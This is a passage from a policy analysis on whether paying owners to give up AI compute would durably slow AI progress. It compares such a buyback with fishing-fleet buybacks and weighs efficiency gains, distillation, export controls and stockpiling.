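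Ho attributes more of the improvement to better training data. He notes that models improved in the year before he wrote, even though training compute grew little. Developers could probably keep improving their data after a buyback, but they would need some compute to generate artificial examples.

A public contest shows how efficiency improves when models don't grow. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, using eight H100 chips and the same data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the contest and older training records to estimate an efficiency gain of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, or about 2.2-fold including better data and better use of it. Some of the winning tricks probably wouldn't work on larger models. Still, if a buyback stopped compute from growing, a gain of about 2-fold a year would be a more sensible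 guess than 10-fold.

### Chips that do more per watt

If a government paid owners of AI compute to give up electricity supply, the owners could also regain computing capacity by installing more efficient chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tracked Nvidia's most powerful chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. The number of 16-bit operations per watt rose by about 55 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in AI hardware's energy efficiency at roughly 40 per cent a year.

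At those rates, an owner who gave up half a site's power could regain the lost computing in about 19 to 25 months by replacing every chip. Some work depends more on how fast a chip moves data to and from its memory. By that measure, performance per watt rose by only 19 per cent a year, so recovery would take almost four years.

Better software would shorten these times. If each year software efficiency tripled and chips did 40 per cent more work per watt, the owner would be back at the old level in about six months.

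### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. This saves compute for the student's developer, but someone still had to train the teacher.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said the method let developers reuse the output of one expensive query.

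A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is common in China, but not how much of the gap it closed. To find out, researchers would need to train similar models with and without the American outputs. Reuters also notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, which is hard to reconcile with the official's claim.

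Distillation would weaken a buyback most if only some countries took part, because developers in those countries could distil models trained elsewhere. If every leading developer lost compute, better models to distil from would appear more slowly. Developers who were behind could still use distillation to catch up, but it would help much less with surpassing the best existing model.

### How long a halving would last

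If a buyback halves every developer's compute and the amount of hardware then stays fixed, efficiency growth by a factor of *g* each year makes up the loss in log 2 ÷ log *g* years. That is 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months, if efficiency triples each year, and about 23 years at the 3 per cent a year often assumed for fishing boats.

| Estimate of yearly efficiency growth | Rate | Time to offset a halving |
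|---|---|---|
| Fishing boats, European Commission | 1.03-fold | 23 years |
| Gundlach, small models with fixed data | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–23 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Tadepalli, several estimates combined | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, running models | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Ho, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| MIRI, catching up with existing models | 60-fold | 2 months |

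These times compare developers only with their own past, which makes a buyback look almost pointless. After 7.6 months at the threefold rate, developers who gave up half their chips can do as much as before, but they could have done twice as much if they had kept them all. Similarly, a fleet can regain its old catching power and still be smaller than it would have been without a buyback.

If efficiency grows as fast with the buyback as it would have without it, developers stay 7.6 months behind for as long as the hardware stays halved. The last column of the table therefore also gives the delay the buyback causes. The delay is longer if efficiency grows more slowly, about 18 months at the contest's rate.

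The delay would shrink if chip makers kept adding to the stock. If hardware grew 2.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the buyback would put developers about four months behind at first. After one year they would be about five weeks behind, and after two years only two weeks.

### Whether scarcity speeds up efficiency research

A buyback leaks through efficiency only if it makes efficiency grow faster than it would have otherwise. Suppose a buyback halved compute and raised the yearly efficiency gain from 3-fold to 3.5-fold. The extra growth would take four and a half years to offset the cut. If the gain instead fell to 2.5-fold, the shortfall in effective compute, relative to no buyback, would widen from 50 to 58 per cent within a year.

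Researchers need compute to test their ideas, which is the main reason to expect a slowdown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments among the possible bottlenecks in AI research. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. A company that sold chips could therefore protect its next model by cancelling experiments, but it would have fewer new methods for later models.

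Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more or better researchers could make up for missing compute. They used figures on staff, wages and chip costs at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, companies could replace compute with researchers fairly easily. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, companies could hardly do so. The data are too weak to show which result is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and, for lack of better figures, they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute.

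*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow efficiency research dramatically, and that scarcity might push researchers towards methods that need less compute.

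His figures leave out failed experiments and many later tests on larger models, so they understate the compute that researchers used. The compute behind each innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Even so, leading developers each use the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s or more, and losing half would leave them far above the caps he considered.

There is less evidence that scarcity makes research faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls held back innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But these were chip companies rather than AI developers, and a rise in patents doesn't show that research became more productive.

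AI companies also had strong reasons to save compute before anyone restricted it. Epoch AI's *Publications* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a method that saved a tenth of that would be worth almost $1 billion a quarter. A buyback would make such savings somewhat more valuable but leave less compute for finding them, so it seems more likely to slow efficiency gains modestly than to speed them up.

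AI systems that do research could change this. In Tadepalli's model, better efficiency lets a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, who then improve efficiency further. Progress keeps accelerating if AI can take over research tasks quickly enough and if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency. His central estimate is that each doubling of research yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, but the range of 0.45 to 2.52 extends below one, so it is unclear whether the second condition holds.

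The number of chips does not appear in either condition, so in this model a buyback could delay a self-sustaining acceleration but not prevent one. However, the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new AI models, and a shortage of compute for either could slow or stop the acceleration.

### Export controls and advance buying

There is no record of anyone buying chips in the hope of selling them to a government. The nearest case is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

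The restrictions began in October 2022. Nvidia then developed the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that complied with the rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Officials closed loopholes in October 2023 and December 2024, and in early 2025 they required more countries to apply for licences, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

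The rules have moved in both directions. In January 2026, Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that a recent change could shrink the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November 2026 the US government said it would tighten China's access again.

Nvidia kept to US export rules with the H800 while selling as capable a chip as it could. British boats similarly grew deeper because the official score was based only on length, breadth and engine power. A compute buyback that counted only chips above some level of performance would give makers the same reason to design chips just below that level.

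*Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Chinese companies also stockpiled chips and found ways to use restricted ones through cloud services. It is harder to establish how much of their buying the controls caused, because demand for AI chips was rising everywhere. A good test would compare monthly orders from China with those from countries the controls did not cover, before and after each announcement.

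Stockpiling delays the effect of a ban. A company that needs 1,000 chips a month and buys 6,000 extra before the deadline can carry on as planned for six months. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that a state expecting a worldwide ban on advanced AI could also secretly stockpile chips.

### Why a ban differs from a payment

A company that stockpiles chips before a ban wants to use them, whereas people in the fishing models who expect a buyback build boats because the government will pay for them. The response to export controls is therefore evidence that chip companies and their customers react to limits they expect, but not that anyone would invest in order to collect compensation.

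If a buyback didn't limit new chips, nobody would have a reason to stockpile them for later use, because they could buy more afterwards. If the government combined the buyback with a production limit, companies would want to stockpile chips to use during the shortage, and perhaps extra ones to sell to the government.

However, holding chips for a future payment would be expensive, whereas an idle fishing licence costs little to keep and may gain value. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. If a chip costs $30,000 today, equal performance should cost about $20,000 a year from now. If a government then paid the market price, someone who had kept the chip idle would lose about $10,000.

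That protection would disappear if the government refunded the original price. It would also be weaker when prices were steady, as they nearly were until mid-2024, or if a coming production limit pushed them up. Officials could reduce the problem by basing payments on what the same performance cost before anyone expected the scheme, with a deduction for age.

### Fishing remedies applied to compute

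Of the methods fisheries managers have tried to stop capacity from returning, a cap on additions has the best support for compute. Washington State and New England had no rule against reusing idle permits, and Europe's ceilings left room for the fleet to grow. AI chips would come back much faster than boats. Barnett argues that officials could track new chips more easily than those already sold, because few factories make them and few suppliers provide the memory and machinery. The cap would have to cover total computing power, since chipmakers could get around a limit on each chip's performance by designing chips to stay within it, as Nvidia did with the H800.

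Even a firm cap on compute would not hold back efficiency gains. If efficiency tripled each year, the government would have to cut the stock of compute by two-thirds a year to keep total capability constant. At the contest's rate of 1.6-fold a year, it would still have to cut the stock by more than a third a year.

Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research. He suggests tracking the relatively few leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, but accepts that this would be hard to enforce. It would work even less well if AI systems did the research. Fisheries inspectors can see a banned type of net, but a better training method may leave nothing for an inspector to find.

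A control date would be cheaper and easier to adopt. A law passed in June could pay only for chips that owners were already running in January, so nobody could profit by buying more once the plan became public. The Pacific groundfish buyback worked this way, ranking boats by catches from years that had ended before Congress acted. Officials would need reliable records of who had which chips on the chosen date. Barnett notes that a few large data centres hold most AI computing power, which would make those records easier to compile, but smuggled chips may leave none. A control date also would not stop companies from stockpiling chips for their own use.

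Paying according to past use has a more mixed record. It helped officials on the Pacific coast buy productive boats but left every idle permit available. In compute, this approach would avoid payments for the 20 to 40 per cent of chips that were not yet running at the end of 2025. But owners were about to install most of those chips and could put them where the sold ones had been. A test of past use would therefore save public money, but it would not secure a lasting cut unless owners also gave up the electricity connection. Officials would have to use records from before the buyback announcement, because an owner could easily run pointless calculations to make a chip look busy.

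A promise never to pay again has the weakest support. British Columbia ran one salmon buyback after another, and the EU reopened scrapping aid soon after ending it. A government buying compute would face pressure to pay again within months, since new chips would quickly replace the ones it destroyed. American chip rules have also changed so often since 2022 that companies would have little reason to believe a promise about the next ten years.

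Making the remaining owners pay for a buyback might work better than a promise. In Munro and Sumaila's example, nobody built boats to sell to the buyback when the owners who stayed had to cover its whole cost. AI companies might accept a levy if a production cap made their remaining chips more valuable. Without a cap, they would be paying to remove chips that their competitors could soon replace.
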